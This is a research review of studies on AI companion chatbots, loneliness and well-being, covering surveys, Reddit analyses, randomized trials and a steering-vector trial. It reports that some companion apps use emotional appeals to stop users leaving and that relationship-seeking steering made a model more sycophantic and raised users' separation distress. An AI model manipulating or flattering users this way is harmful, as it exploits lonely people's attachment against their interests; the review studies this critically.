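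The researchers measured companionship use in three ways, with very different results. Companionship was the main reason for using the chatbot for 11.8% of users, but 51.0% described the relationship with words such as "friend" or "romantic partner", and 92.9% of the donors had at least one chat that a language model classified as companionship. Many people who come for entertainment evidently end up with something more personal, though some of these chats are role-play, and a user who flirts with a character in a story may not regard that character as a companion.

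Well-being was the average rating of six statements, including one about feeling lonely and one about having people who offer support. Lower well-being here therefore partly means greater loneliness. The regressions adjusted for age, gender, relationship status and how long people had used the platform.

| Measure of companionship use | Difference in well-being | Change in that difference with more intense use | Change with more self-disclosure |
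|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason for use | −0.48 | −0.31 | −0.38 |
| Own description of the relationship | −0.32 | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.11 (not significant) |
| Share of donated chats | −0.27 | −0.13 (not significant) | No usable estimate |

Zhang and colleagues label these coefficients as standardized, but the survey regressions have intercepts of about 4.6, which implies that they left well-being in questionnaire points. So people who came mainly for companionship scored about half a point lower than otherwise similar users. The association is negative for all three measures of companionship, so it doesn't depend on one definition.

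The findings about intensity and disclosure are less robust because they are significant only for the first measure and depend on the roughly 133 people who picked companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot.

Among users who did not come for companionship, each additional standard deviation of intensity went with 0.30 points more well-being. Among those who did, the slope was about zero (0.30 − 0.31), so more intense users were neither better nor worse off than less intense ones. Part of the association in the first group may come from the intensity scale, which covers emotional connection to chatbots as well as time spent and the number of chatbots used. People in good spirits may rate that connection more highly.

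Among people who came for companionship, each standard deviation increase in willingness to confide in the chatbot was associated with about 0.30 points lower well-being (0.08 − 0.38), compared with slightly higher well-being among other users. In the donated chats, 60.8% of conversations with a lot of disclosure were about emotional distress, and 18.0% involved suicidal thoughts. Confiding in a chatbot might make people feel worse, but people also confide more when they are already distressed. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts was probably struggling before opening the app, and a single survey can't show which came first.

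### Small networks and heavy use

Zhang and colleagues also asked how many relatives and friends each person could talk to about private matters. People with smaller networks were more willing to confide in the chatbot. They were also slightly more likely to use it mainly for companionship, with a difference of three percentage points for each standard deviation in network size.

*AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the university's own account, goes further. It links intense use among people with small networks to poor well-being, most strongly when they sought companionship. In the regressions, however, more intense use went with higher well-being. Each standard deviation (SD) of intensity went with 0.25 points more well-being for someone with an average network, and 0.36 points more for someone whose network was one SD smaller.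 The table below shows what the coefficients imply for four kinds of user, compared with someone average on both measures.

| | Light use (1 SD below average) | Heavy use (1 SD above average) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network (1 SD below average) | −0.87 | −0.15 |
| Large network (1 SD above average) | 0.37 | 0.65 |

Heavy users with small networks score below average, which may be where the university's description came from. But they score much higher than light users with equally small networks. If these associations were causal, isolated people would gain the most from heavy use. A single survey isn't enough to support that conclusion, but the conclusion that heavy use harms them is no better supported.

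In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that companionship use was more strongly associated with lower well-being among people with small networks. The coefficient for the combination of companionship and network size was 0.07 (*p* = 0.51), and a Bayesian comparison favoured the model without the combination by 6.55 to 1. They also report an equivalence test, meant to show that an effect is too small to matter, with limits of ±0.10. However, the 95% interval for the coefficient runs from −0.14 to 0.28, wider than those limits, so the test presumably used a different scale.

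The survey can't rule out a sizeable difference in questionnaire points. At the top of that interval, companionship use would be associated with half a point less well-being among people with small networks and slightly more well-being among people with large ones. When companionship use is measured from people's own descriptions, the estimate is almost exactly zero and the interval is narrower, from −0.12 to 0.15.

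### The same platform a year later

In their follow-up, Zhang and colleagues started with 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. Most of the rest had left Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. Those who returned had used the chatbot less intensely at the start and had reported lower well-being than those who did not.

To correct for this, the researchers first modelled each person's chance of returning, then added a term based on that chance to their main equations. This method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but not how they feel. The researchers used the number of tasks each person had successfully completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted returning. It is harder to establish that this number is unrelated to well-being, since people who do hundreds of online surveys may spend more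 time at home.

Average life satisfaction was 4.99 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second. This apparent decline may be partly due to which participants returned for the second survey, and the study had no comparison group of people who don't use Character.AI.

The paper's main claim is that sustained use goes with lower well-being because users see less of other people. This claim comes from a path model, which splits an association into steps and multiplies them. At the second survey, each additional SD in intensity of use went with 0.17 SD less time with others in person, and each additional SD of time in person went with about 0.14 SD higher well-being. The association through in-person contact is −0.17 × 0.14, or about −0.02 SD.

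This is consistent with displacement, but the effect is tiny. All three quantities come from the same survey, so people's well-being might equally have dropped first, after which they stopped going out and filled the time with a chatbot.

The longitudinal part of the analysis gave less striking results. After adjustment for initial well-being and later use, initial intensity of use had a coefficient of −0.03 for well-being a year later (*p* = 0.51). There was also an indirect association of −0.03 through later use, since intense users tended to remain intense users. The sum, −0.06, is the closest counterpart to *b* in a cross-lagged model. With only two surveys, the researchers couldn't estimate a separate baseline for each person.

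### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied what people wrote on Reddit instead of using questionnaires. They searched Reddit's main Replika forum for people who wrote "my Replika" or "my Rep" and found 3,451. They collected everything each person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after their first post or comment in any Replika forum.

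The three comparison groups were people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa; and in two general forums about films and cute animals. Members of the last group had no starting date, so they were given made-up dates whose spread matched that of the Replika users' dates.

Yuan and colleagues then made the groups more alike by propensity score matching. They used people's posts from before the starting date to estimate each person's probability of belonging to the Replika group, which is called a propensity score. The estimate was based on how often people posted, their 500 most common words, the emotional tone of their language, and how often they expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The researchers sorted people into 100 bands by score and dropped the bands with too few people, which left 70 bands containing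 1,984 Replika users. They then compared users within each band.

Finally, they estimated a difference in differences, which is the change in the Replika group minus the change in a comparison group over the same period. Subtracting removes the effect of anything fixed about a person and anything that affected all Reddit users equally, such as a pandemic winter. The result is the effect of Replika only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without it, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption.

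Yuan and colleagues found that Replika users came to express more loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts relative to all three comparison groups. The users also wrote more about other people and relationships. For loneliness, the relative differences were 63% to 106%. Because posts about loneliness are rare, the absolute difference in differences was only 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points, or about five extra posts in a thousand.

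These increases are relative to the comparison groups. If the before-and-after figures are proportional changes, as the other columns imply, loneliness in Replika users' posts rose by only about 3%, while it fell by 30% to 47% in the comparison groups. Most of the gap would then come from other people sounding less lonely. Suicidal thoughts did rise by about 12% in the Replika group, while they fell by 10% to 19% in the others.

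Matching can produce such a pattern even if Replika has no effect. Suppose Replika users typically express loneliness in 2 posts out of 100 and ChatGPT users in 1. To match a typical Replika user, the researchers need a ChatGPT user with 2 lonely posts in 100, who has probably had an unusually lonely year. The next year, that person drifts back towards 1 while the Replika user stays at 2, so the researchers would wrongly attribute an extra lonely post per hundred to Replika. Yuan and colleagues checked that the groups had moved in parallel before the starting date, but this may not reveal the problem, because matching has already made the groups similar in that period.

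The starting date is also a problem. It is the date of a person's first post in a Replika forum, and they may have used the app for months by then. All their posts in those forums come after that date, so unless the researchers removed them, the topic of the person's writing changes just when the treatment is supposed to begin. Someone who starts writing about a companion will use more words about relationships and being alone, and someone who joins a ChatGPT forum will write more about software.

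In early 2023, near the start of the sampling period, Replika's developer abruptly removed erotic role-play from the app, and many users were distraught. If someone first came to the forum because they were grieving the change in their Replika partner, the study would count them as a new user who became more distressed, even though the harm came from losing a companion.

### What posts cannot show

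Yuan and colleagues used classifiers that label a post as lonely or not from its words and were about 90% accurate on test data. When lonely posts are rare, most of the posts such a classifier flags can be wrong. If 10 posts in 1,000 are lonely and the classifier is right 90% of the time about both kinds, it flags 9 of the 10 and another 99 that are not lonely. Small shifts in vocabulary among those 99 could hide a real change in the number of lonely posts.

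People can also write more about loneliness without feeling lonelier. A forum where others admit to being lonely makes it easier to say so, and saying so might help. Reddit posts also don't show how often people eat with colleagues or call family. The closest substitute in the study was the ratio of replies people wrote to new posts they started, which fell relative to two comparison groups but not relative to the general comparison group.

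The researchers also interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, some of whom talked about their relationships with other people. One man whose conversations with a friend kept fizzling out tried out what he wanted to say on a character that resembled her, and found that it helped him order his thoughts. A woman said that Replika was enough for her and that she no longer saw the need for friends. She said she had tried to put people first but ended up in bed chatting with Replika. The first case fits stimulation and the second fits displacement, so both probably happen. Interviews with 18 volunteers can't show how often each happens, and they leave out anyone who gave up on a chatbot, because all the volunteers were active users.

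Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the study as one of the first causal examinations of its kind, but the paper itself states that matching can't establish true causality, because events in people's lives offline may have influenced what they wrote.

### Do companions help the connected and harm the isolated?

Many people now interpret these findings to mean that chatbots add to the social lives of people with strong ties but replace human company for isolated people. "How AI companions could deepen social inequality" (2026), by Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen (who also worked on the Replika study) and Liu Nan, is the fullest statement of this view. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), the paper argues that people with strong ties use companions to rehearse hard conversations or to cope until a friend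 is free, while isolated people use them instead of company, get less practice with others and lose social skills. The paper offers a framework for existing evidence and reports no new trial.

The idea has a precedent in research on internet use. In 1998, the "Internet Paradox" study by Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University found that new internet users reported small increases in loneliness and depression. According to SmarterArticles, a follow-up of the same households, reported in 2002, found that the harm had largely disappeared. In a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and people with plenty of support, and worse ones for introverts and people with little, a pattern Kraut's team called "rich get richer".

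The early harm may have faded because people got used to the internet, because more of their friends came online, or because it was partly a chance result. The second explanation could not apply to a companion chatbot, since the user's friends won't join them there. Still, the internet findings are a reason not to predict a technology's later effects from its first year. Kraut also co-wrote both Character.AI studies, and in the first, the corresponding test of companionship use against network size found no clear difference.

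A rival explanation is that isolated people were already getting worse. Suppose that, without a chatbot, isolated users' well-being would fall by 0.3 points over a year and connected users' well-being would stay the same, and that a chatbot raises everyone's well-being by 0.1. By the end of the year, isolated users would have dropped by 0.2 and connected users would have gained 0.1. The chatbot would have helped both groups equally, but it would look as if it had harmed the isolated users. Comparing isolated users with non-users who were just as isolated and declining just as fast would reveal this.

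None of the chatbot studies above makes quite that comparison, but some provide relevant evidence. Folk and Dunn found with both measures that loneliness comes before chatbot use, as the rival explanation requires. The parallel trends in the Replika study are some evidence against a long, steady decline before people joined the forum, but not against a sudden setback. For example, someone whose marriage ended in March and who started using Replika in April would have seemed fine until March.

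Other evidence also gives the inequality claim little direct support. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and could explain about half of the variation in their loneliness. The size of people's social networks, neuroticism and problematic use predicted loneliness, but usage did not directly predict it. This is consistent with people's circumstances mattering more than their hours with a chatbot, although chatbots might do harm through problematic use.

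Good evidence shows that isolated people are more likely to seek companionship from chatbots and that they are worse off than other users. It is still a hypothesis that the same chatbot affects them differently. To test it, researchers would have to randomly assign chatbots to isolated and connected people and compare the effects. In a three-week randomized trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, weak social ties did not change the effects, but the trial studied advice, not companionship. The Association for Psychological Science reports that it is still unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people at all.

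## Trials that compare a chatbot with a stranger, a diary or a word game

Random assignment removes the self-selection that hampered the surveys, but researchers still have to choose what the other participants do instead, so every effect they report is a difference between two activities. They have compared talking to a companion chatbot with talking to a stranger, writing in a diary, watching YouTube, playing word games and doing nothing for fifteen minutes. The results range from a clear benefit to none.

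### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports four experiments. In the first, the researchers paid adults to spend 15 minutes in one of five ways. Some chatted with Jessie, a talkative companion that the researchers had built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. Others chatted with the same program after being told it was a person, chatted with another participant, watched YouTube, or sat alone without any device. Participants rated their loneliness before and afterwards on three statements from the UCLA scale, with scores of up to 100.

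Loneliness fell by 6.8 points (0.25 SD) among people who knowingly chatted with the chatbot, by 7.1 among those who chatted with a person, and by 3.1 among those who watched YouTube. It rose by 4.9 points among those who did nothing. The chatbot's estimated benefit therefore depends on which group it is compared with.

| Chatbot compared with | Extra fall in loneliness (points) | Approximate 95% interval |
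|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 11.7 | 6.8 to 16.5 |
| Watching YouTube | 3.7 | −1.0 to 8.4 |
| Chatting with a person | −0.4 | −7.0 to 6.3 |

The intervals are calculated from the reported changes and test statistics. The chatbot group clearly did better than the group that did nothing, but about two fifths of the difference came from the latter getting lonelier. The difference between the chatbot and YouTube groups could be due to chance, even though only the chatbot group's fall in loneliness was statistically significant. The claim that the chatbot was "on par" with a person is also imprecise, since either could have been better by six or seven points.

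The groups were small because the researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly for failing a confusing comprehension question. The results were similar with those people included. A more serious problem is that anyone who waited more than a minute for a human partner was moved to the group with the disguised chatbot, so assignment to a human partner was not fully random.

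The journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), includes evidence that distraction and self-disclosure alone don't explain why the chatbot reduced loneliness. Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a talk by De Freitas, reports that the chatbot reduced loneliness more than YouTube, which distracts people, and more than journaling, which lets them disclose things about themselves.

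### What "feeling heard" explains

De Freitas and colleagues wanted to know why the chatbot helped. They randomly assigned 1,381 people to 15 minutes with one of three chatbots, all built on GPT-4. The first was a caring companion. The second was an assistant instructed to be formal, concise and unemotional. The third could only convert units, do basic arithmetic and correct grammar, and it declined everything else.

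| Chatbot | Change in loneliness | Feeling heard (out of 100) | Rated performance (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | −8.7 | 70.6 | 82.3 |
| Unemotional assistant | −2.1 | 24.9 | 68.9 |
| Limited chatbot | +0.5 | 11.5 | 51.2 |

The companion reduced loneliness by 6.6 points more than the assistant did. The researchers used a mediation analysis, a kind of path model, to estimate how much of that gap runs through the feeling of being heard. The companion scored 45.8 points higher than the assistant on feeling heard, and each extra point of feeling heard went with a further fall in loneliness of about 0.133 points. Multiplying the two gives 6.1 points, nearly the whole gap. The same sum for performance gives 13.3 × 0.087, or about 1.2 points. (The paper gives 2.7 for this comparison and 1.2 for the one with the limited chatbot, but the multiplication shows that it has them the wrong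 way round.)

Only the first number in each product comes from random assignment, which shows that the companion made people feel more heard. The researchers didn't randomly assign people using the same chatbot to feel more or less heard, so the 0.133 is a correlation. Someone who enjoys the chat, or is in a generous mood when answering the questions, will probably report feeling both more heard and less lonely. The experiment is good evidence that a warm chatbot relieves loneliness more than a cold one, but weaker evidence that feeling heard is the reason.

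The experiment also provides little evidence about ordinary assistants, because the version it used had instructions to avoid emotional responses, whereas people who confide in ChatGPT usually get sympathy.

In a final experiment, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the conversation, in case people asked beforehand had guessed what to expect. Users of the companion scored 11.3 points (0.40 SD) lower on loneliness than users of the limited chatbot, so asking twice did not create the effect. However, 15 minutes with a chatbot that will discuss only grammar is a weak comparison.

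### The same conversation every day for a week

In a longer experiment, De Freitas and colleagues had one group talk to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for seven days, while a control group only reported their loneliness each day. The companion ran on GPT-4 and kept a summary of what each user had told it. The results cover the 314 chatbot users and 362 control participants who completed all seven days. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23% against 14%), but including the dropouts gave similar results.

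Chatbot users' average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it, a drop of 0.20 SD. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each later day. After their sessions, chatbot users were also less lonely than the control group, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days.

Loneliness gradually fell over the week in both groups, although the control group had talked to nobody. The researchers suggest that participants may have found the daily check-ins caring.

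A third group only imagined the week and predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each session. They predicted an average fall of 4.4 points, while actual users reported 5.9. The researchers conclude that people underestimate chatbots. But people who had never used this chatbot could guess the direction of the result and most of its size, so a participant who wanted to be helpful would have known what to answer.

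The most important comparison for judging lasting relief is between chatbot users' loneliness before a session and the control group's. In the researchers' model, the control group's average is about five points above the chatbot users' after-session score, or roughly 36. Chatbot users averaged 36.6 before their sessions, so by the next session they were about as lonely as people who had no chatbot.

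If each session lowered loneliness by six points and half of that relief remained a day later, users would start the second session three points below the control group and the third 4.5 points below, and the gap would approach six. Over the seven days, their before-session scores would average 4.3 points below the control group's. The data show no gap in that direction, but the estimate is uncertain by four or five points either way, so some relief may carry over from one day to the next.

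De Freitas (2026) accepts this reading in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. He writes that the benefits "do not accumulate across sessions" and describes them as acute rather than durable.

### Two weeks of texting a fellow student

Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia tested directly for lasting effects in the trial of 296 first-semester students. They measured loneliness before the trial and again on day 15, whereas De Freitas and colleagues had measured it minutes after a chat. The students used Discord, a messaging app. The chatbot, Sam, had instructions to listen, validate feelings and check in. Students with human partners had to send at least one meaningful message a day. Students in both groups exchanged about eight to ten messages a day.

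*Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that, by the end, students who texted another student were less lonely than those who wrote a sentence a day, while students who texted the chatbot Sam were as lonely as the diary writers. Only the students who texted another student were less lonely than at the start.

Since the diary group did not improve, settling in at university can't easily explain why the texters did.

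The finding about the chatbot is imprecise. With about 99 students per group, an unadjusted 95% interval would extend 0.28 SD either side of the estimate, so Sam could have reduced loneliness by 0.15 SD more than the diary did without the trial detecting it. The students who texted each other were in pairs, so if one partner's loneliness affects the other's, they provide less information than the same number of unpaired students.

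According to UBC, students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after writing in the diary. In this trial, the chatbot therefore did better than the diary within the day, but about the same after two weeks.

After the trial, students with a human partner were the most likely to continue, followed by those with the chatbot and then the diary writers. Petrova adds that a third of the students with human partners exchanged contact details, while very few students kept talking to Sam. Those who exchanged details may have gained an acquaintance, so the trial's effect on their social contact could keep growing after the last survey.

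The choice of human partner may explain why a chatbot matched a person in the Harvard experiment but not in the Vancouver one. In the Harvard experiment, participants talked for 15 minutes to an anonymous online worker. The partner in Vancouver was also a stranger, but was starting at the same university in the same term and might attend the same lectures, so the two were more likely to become friends.

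### Objections to the students' trial

The students and their partners met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting. De Freitas says this may help explain the result, and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

The memory objection is reasonable, since a good friend would remember a student's exam the next day. But the companion in his own week-long experiment did remember, and its benefits didn't accumulate either. The face-to-face meeting is a more serious confound. A trial that paired students entirely online would show how much of the benefit comes from texting a person and how much from having met them. For someone deciding how to help first-year students, though, being able to meet is part of what makes a human partner useful.

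Li offers another explanation, that people need to give care as well as receive it. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students expressed far less empathy towards Sam than towards each other. If feeling cared for were enough, Sam should have done at least as well as the human partners. This is still a guess, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to give more or less support. Students who got on well with a partner would have shown them more concern and also felt less lonely.

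If Li is right, a developer might try to make up for what chatbots lack by making one seem to need care. Some developers already do this. De Freitas describes an audit in which he and his colleagues found five companion apps that used emotional appeals when users tried to leave, such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These messages kept people talking for longer, but that doesn't show they made anyone less lonely.

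### Three weeks of Replika or word games

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano of Princeton University ran a longer trial with a commercial companion. For *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, they randomly assigned 183 adults to either chat with Replika or play *New York Times* word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants sent screenshots as proof, and both groups did their assigned activity an average of 6.6 days a week. In all, 155 people finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

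The researchers used the full 20-statement UCLA scale and an 18-item social health scale. The social health scale covers how people feel about their friendships, family relationships and place in their community, so it comes closer to assessing satisfaction with relationships than most measures in this field. They also asked participants how harmful or helpful the daily activity had been for their social interactions and their relationships with family and friends.

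None of these outcomes differed significantly between the groups in any survey. With 78 and 77 people in the groups, the 95% interval for a simple comparison extends about 0.31 SD either way. The trial is therefore decent evidence against a large effect of ten minutes a day, good or bad, but it could have missed a small one.

People who chatted with Replika differed from the word-game players on one other measure, reporting more desire for company, support and someone to talk to. On a scale from 1 to 5, they averaged 1.95 after one week, compared with 1.46 for the other group. After two weeks, the averages were 1.94 and 1.49. By day 21, the difference was no longer significant.

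This could be an early sign of stimulation, if talking to Replika gave people an appetite for conversation. But one of the three items is "I want or need support right now", and someone might agree with that because the chatbot hadn't given them enough support. Guingrich and Graziano also made 18 comparisons between the groups, on five measures over up to four surveys, so about one significant difference would be likely by chance. The same people answered in both weeks, so a chance difference in week one could easily have persisted into week two.

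Four weeks after the trial, the researchers asked participants whether they had carried on, and 65 people in each group replied. Of these, 40 had kept playing word games and 14 had kept using Replika, though only six of the 14 were still using it at the four-week follow-up. Among people assigned at random, then, Replika was less habit-forming than word games. A few of them may still have formed a strong habit, and people who seek out a companion may form stronger ones.

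### Why the result about humanlike chatbots is weaker evidence

Guingrich and Graziano put more emphasis on a second analysis, of anthropomorphism, the tendency to see a thing as having human qualities such as feelings or consciousness. Within the Replika group, people who wanted more company on the first day tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike. Those who saw it as more humanlike tended to report that it had affected their social lives more. In the researchers' mediation model, the two links have coefficients of 0.54 and 0.30, which multiply to 0.16 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.33). Guingrich and Graziano suggest that chatbots come to affect people's relationships in this way, and that this may be cause for concern.

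Participants were randomly assigned to use Replika or play word games, but how much they wanted company and how humanlike they found Replika were not randomized. The 78 people in the model differed in many other ways, any of which could have produced both links. To test the mechanism, researchers would have to randomize how humanlike a chatbot seems.

The outcome is also a person's opinion of the chatbot's influence rather than a change in their relationships. People who saw Replika as more humanlike did not have significantly different scores on the social health scale. The randomized groups did not differ on the opinion measure, so people who played word games reported about as much influence on their social lives as people who used the companion. Word games seem unlikely to have that influence, so some people probably give higher ratings to whatever they have been using.

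The word-game group supports this suspicion. Players who attributed a mind to the games also reported more social impact, with a coefficient of 0.31, almost the same as the 0.30 for Replika. But wanting company predicted seeing the chatbot as humanlike and did not predict seeing the games that way. The better-supported conclusion is therefore that people who want company are more inclined to see a chatbot as humanlike.

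The outcome in the mediation model is how far each answer was from neutral, so "very harmful" and "very helpful" count equally. When the researchers kept the direction, people who saw Replika as more humanlike reported more *helpful* effects, with correlations between 0.61 and 0.71. These self-reports are reassuring if taken at face value, but doubting them also means doubting the mediation result, which uses the same answers as its outcome.

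### Is a stranger a fair comparison?

Many lonely people have nobody willing to text them every day. For them, the alternative to a chatbot is a diary, the television or nothing, so a friendly student seems to be the wrong comparison for a trial to use.

This reply is right that a comparison should resemble what the person would otherwise do. Marta could ring her sister, so the relevant comparison for her is talking to a person, and a chatbot that only matches a diary may leave her worse off than a call would. A housebound widower whose friends have died might otherwise watch television. If a chat makes him feel better until bedtime, that relief is worth having even if he needs another chat the next day.

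But the reply supports only a claim about momentary relief. Even if the human group is left out of the comparison, the chatbot did no better than the diary at reducing loneliness over two weeks in the Vancouver trial, and no better than word games over three weeks in the Princeton trial.

A chatbot has done better in a trial that compared it with no intervention. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 486 American students to use an app called Flourish for six weeks or to carry on without it. The app's chatbot suggests exercises, some of which involve other people, such as complimenting someone. Loneliness fell in both groups but slightly faster with the app (a standardized coefficient of −0.03, *p* = 0.04), and students' sense of belonging on campus increased.

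The researchers suspect that the real-world activities contributed, which would count as stimulation. The control group had no alternative activity, so the students' expectations could also have produced an effect this small. None of the trial's main results would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app, and a third, De Freitas, holds shares in it.

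PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes a study with a more durable result. Replika users were less lonely after one, three and five months than a comparison group with access to counselling and mental health events, although the two groups started with similar scores. If participants were randomly assigned to use Replika, this would be the best evidence yet of lasting relief.

The trials also include few of the people the reply is about. The Vancouver students reported little loneliness at the start, and the study's senior author, Elizabeth Dunn, says that AI companions might be more valuable to isolated people, such as some elderly adults. According to Sasin, De Freitas found larger benefits among lonelier participants. That fits Dunn's suggestion, but unusually high loneliness scores tend to fall even without a chatbot, so the finding is convincing only if equally lonely people who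 didn't use one improved less.

Isolated people may also respond differently because they are settling for a chatbot. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) let people choose a human or an AI to discuss an emotional experience with, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text chat. Participants rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. Someone who wants to talk to a person but gets a chatbot because nobody is free resembles the participants who chose a human and were assigned the AI.

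Whether a willing stranger is available also depends on who is choosing between a stranger and a chatbot. The researchers paired the students in Vancouver with their partners. A university deciding what to offer its first-years could do the same, so it should compare a chatbot with a pairing scheme, but a student awake at three in the morning doesn't have that option.

Shi and colleagues found that talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had asked for a human. A student who turns to a chatbot because nobody is awake might therefore turn to it again the next afternoon, when a flatmate is around to talk. A trial that compares one night's chat with one night's silence would miss that downside.

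## A trial that varied how strongly the AI seeks a relationship

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, varied how strongly one model's replies encouraged users to bond with it, whereas the trials with strangers, diaries and word games compared a chatbot with another activity. If a user mentions a bad day at work, a relationship-seeking version might reply that it has been thinking of them and feels sad to hear it, while a relationship-avoiding version might list ways to raise the problem with a manager.

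### How a steering vector works

The trial used Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which anyone can download, so researchers can alter its internal calculations while it runs. The model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and processes them through a series of layers. Each layer represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer. This changes the input to the later layers, which changes the model's reply.

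Kirk and colleagues made and used their vector in three steps:

1. Three language models wrote thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. After a fourth model had filtered out the poor ones, almost 16,000 training examples remained.
2. The researchers trained the vector with a method from *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024). Software adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and the others less likely, and subtracting it did the opposite. The model itself stayed the same.
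3. During a conversation, the software multiplied the vector by a chosen number, λ, and added the result to the activations of every token at layer 31.

The third step adds the vector, scaled by a multiplier λ, to the old activations: new activations = old activations + λ × vector. For example, if a token had only three activations, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the vector were (0.4, 0.2, −0.6), a multiplier of 0.5 would give (2.2, −0.9, 0.2), and a multiplier of −1 would give (1.6, −1.2, 1.1).

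The second step needs a score for how well the vector works. Suppose adding the vector triples the probability of a warm reply and halves that of the cold one, so the ratio of warm to cold rises sixfold. The method multiplies the natural logarithm of this factor (1.79) by 0.1 and computes a loss of −log σ(0.179), or about 0.61, where σ is the logistic function. A vector with no effect has a loss of 0.69, and training searches for the vector with the lowest average loss. On a random half of the steps, the software subtracts the vector and scores the opposite change, so negative multipliers work too.

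Because λ can take any value, researchers can vary it like the dose of a drug. Kirk and colleagues used −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and plotted each outcome against λ. A trial of one warm and one cold version can only show which did better, but a dose-response curve like this can also show whether an effect grows steadily, levels off or reverses.

Steering too strongly damages a model's writing. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that most traits are expressed most at low or moderate strength and less beyond that, while coherence falls as strength increases. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), replies became gibberish beyond a coefficient of 0.4, although coefficients from different studies aren't directly comparable because the vectors differ in length. If people in a trial preferred a middle strength, it might be only because the highest strength produced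 bad text. Kirk and colleagues therefore first had 297 people rate conversations at multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5, then used only −1 to 1 in the trial.

Developers usually set a chatbot's manner with written instructions, but users can override those by asking for a different style. When simulated users asked for a less friendly style, models with written instructions dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered models changed by less than 0.25 points, so participants could not easily undo their assigned treatment. But that test used multipliers of ±1.5, and the weaker settings in the trial may be less stable. The unsteered model changed as easily as the instructed ones, so the main analysis compares positive multipliers with negative ones and excludes the unsteered model, whose multiplier is zero.

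The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, so the trial can't separate the effects of an AI seeking a bond from the effects of it agreeing with the user.

### Twenty conversations or one

The main study began with 2,028 British adults, of whom 1,820 finished. They talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of the five multipliers, one of two topics (their own emotional and personal concerns or British government policy), and a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. This made 20 groups of about 100 people, but the main comparison pools them into roughly 800 people with a positive multiplier and 800 with a negative one.

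In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session with the same kinds of assignment, and 1,303 of them answered another survey about a month later.

The table shows the differences between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI in the four-week study. The first three outcomes are on scales of 100 points.

| Outcome | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | 14.5 points | 11.7 to 17.3 |
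| Expecting to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 points | 3.2 to 8.5 |
| Positive mood after a conversation | 2.9 points | 1.7 to 4.1 |
| Emotional health | −0.02 SD | −0.10 to 0.06 |
| Social health | 0.05 SD | −0.04 to 0.13 |

People who had talked to relationship-seeking AI for a month were also more inclined to think that AI systems seem conscious (by 11.0 points) and that they are conscious (by 4.9 points), though most still doubted it.

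### Liking and wanting

Kirk and colleagues borrowed from addiction research the distinction between liking, the pleasure someone gets from a thing, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes and no longer enjoy them. The researchers measured liking by asking participants after every conversation to rate how likeable and engaging the AI was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

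Relationship-seeking AI was more appealing at first, but its appeal faded over the month, while people warmed to the relationship-avoiding versions. Separation distress, however, grew among people using relationship-seeking AI. Participants' sense that the AI understood them and that they were connected to it fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and fell faster the more strongly the AI sought a relationship.

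The lift in mood also shrank but probably did not disappear. Mood after conversations declined by 0.12 points per session with relationship-seeking AI and by 0.04 with relationship-avoiding AI. If the 2.9-point gap between the two is an average over 20 sessions and narrowed by 0.08 points per session, it started at about 3.7 points and ended at about 2.1.

Relationship-seeking AI increased people's wish for AI companionship only when they talked to it repeatedly. In the single-session study, it made no significant difference to that wish a month later (0.6 points, *p* = 0.48). In the four-week study, the topic of conversation mattered at least as much as how strongly the AI sought a relationship. By the end, people who discussed their personal concerns were 7.4 points more interested in future AI companionship than people who discussed politics (95% interval 4.4 to 10.4).

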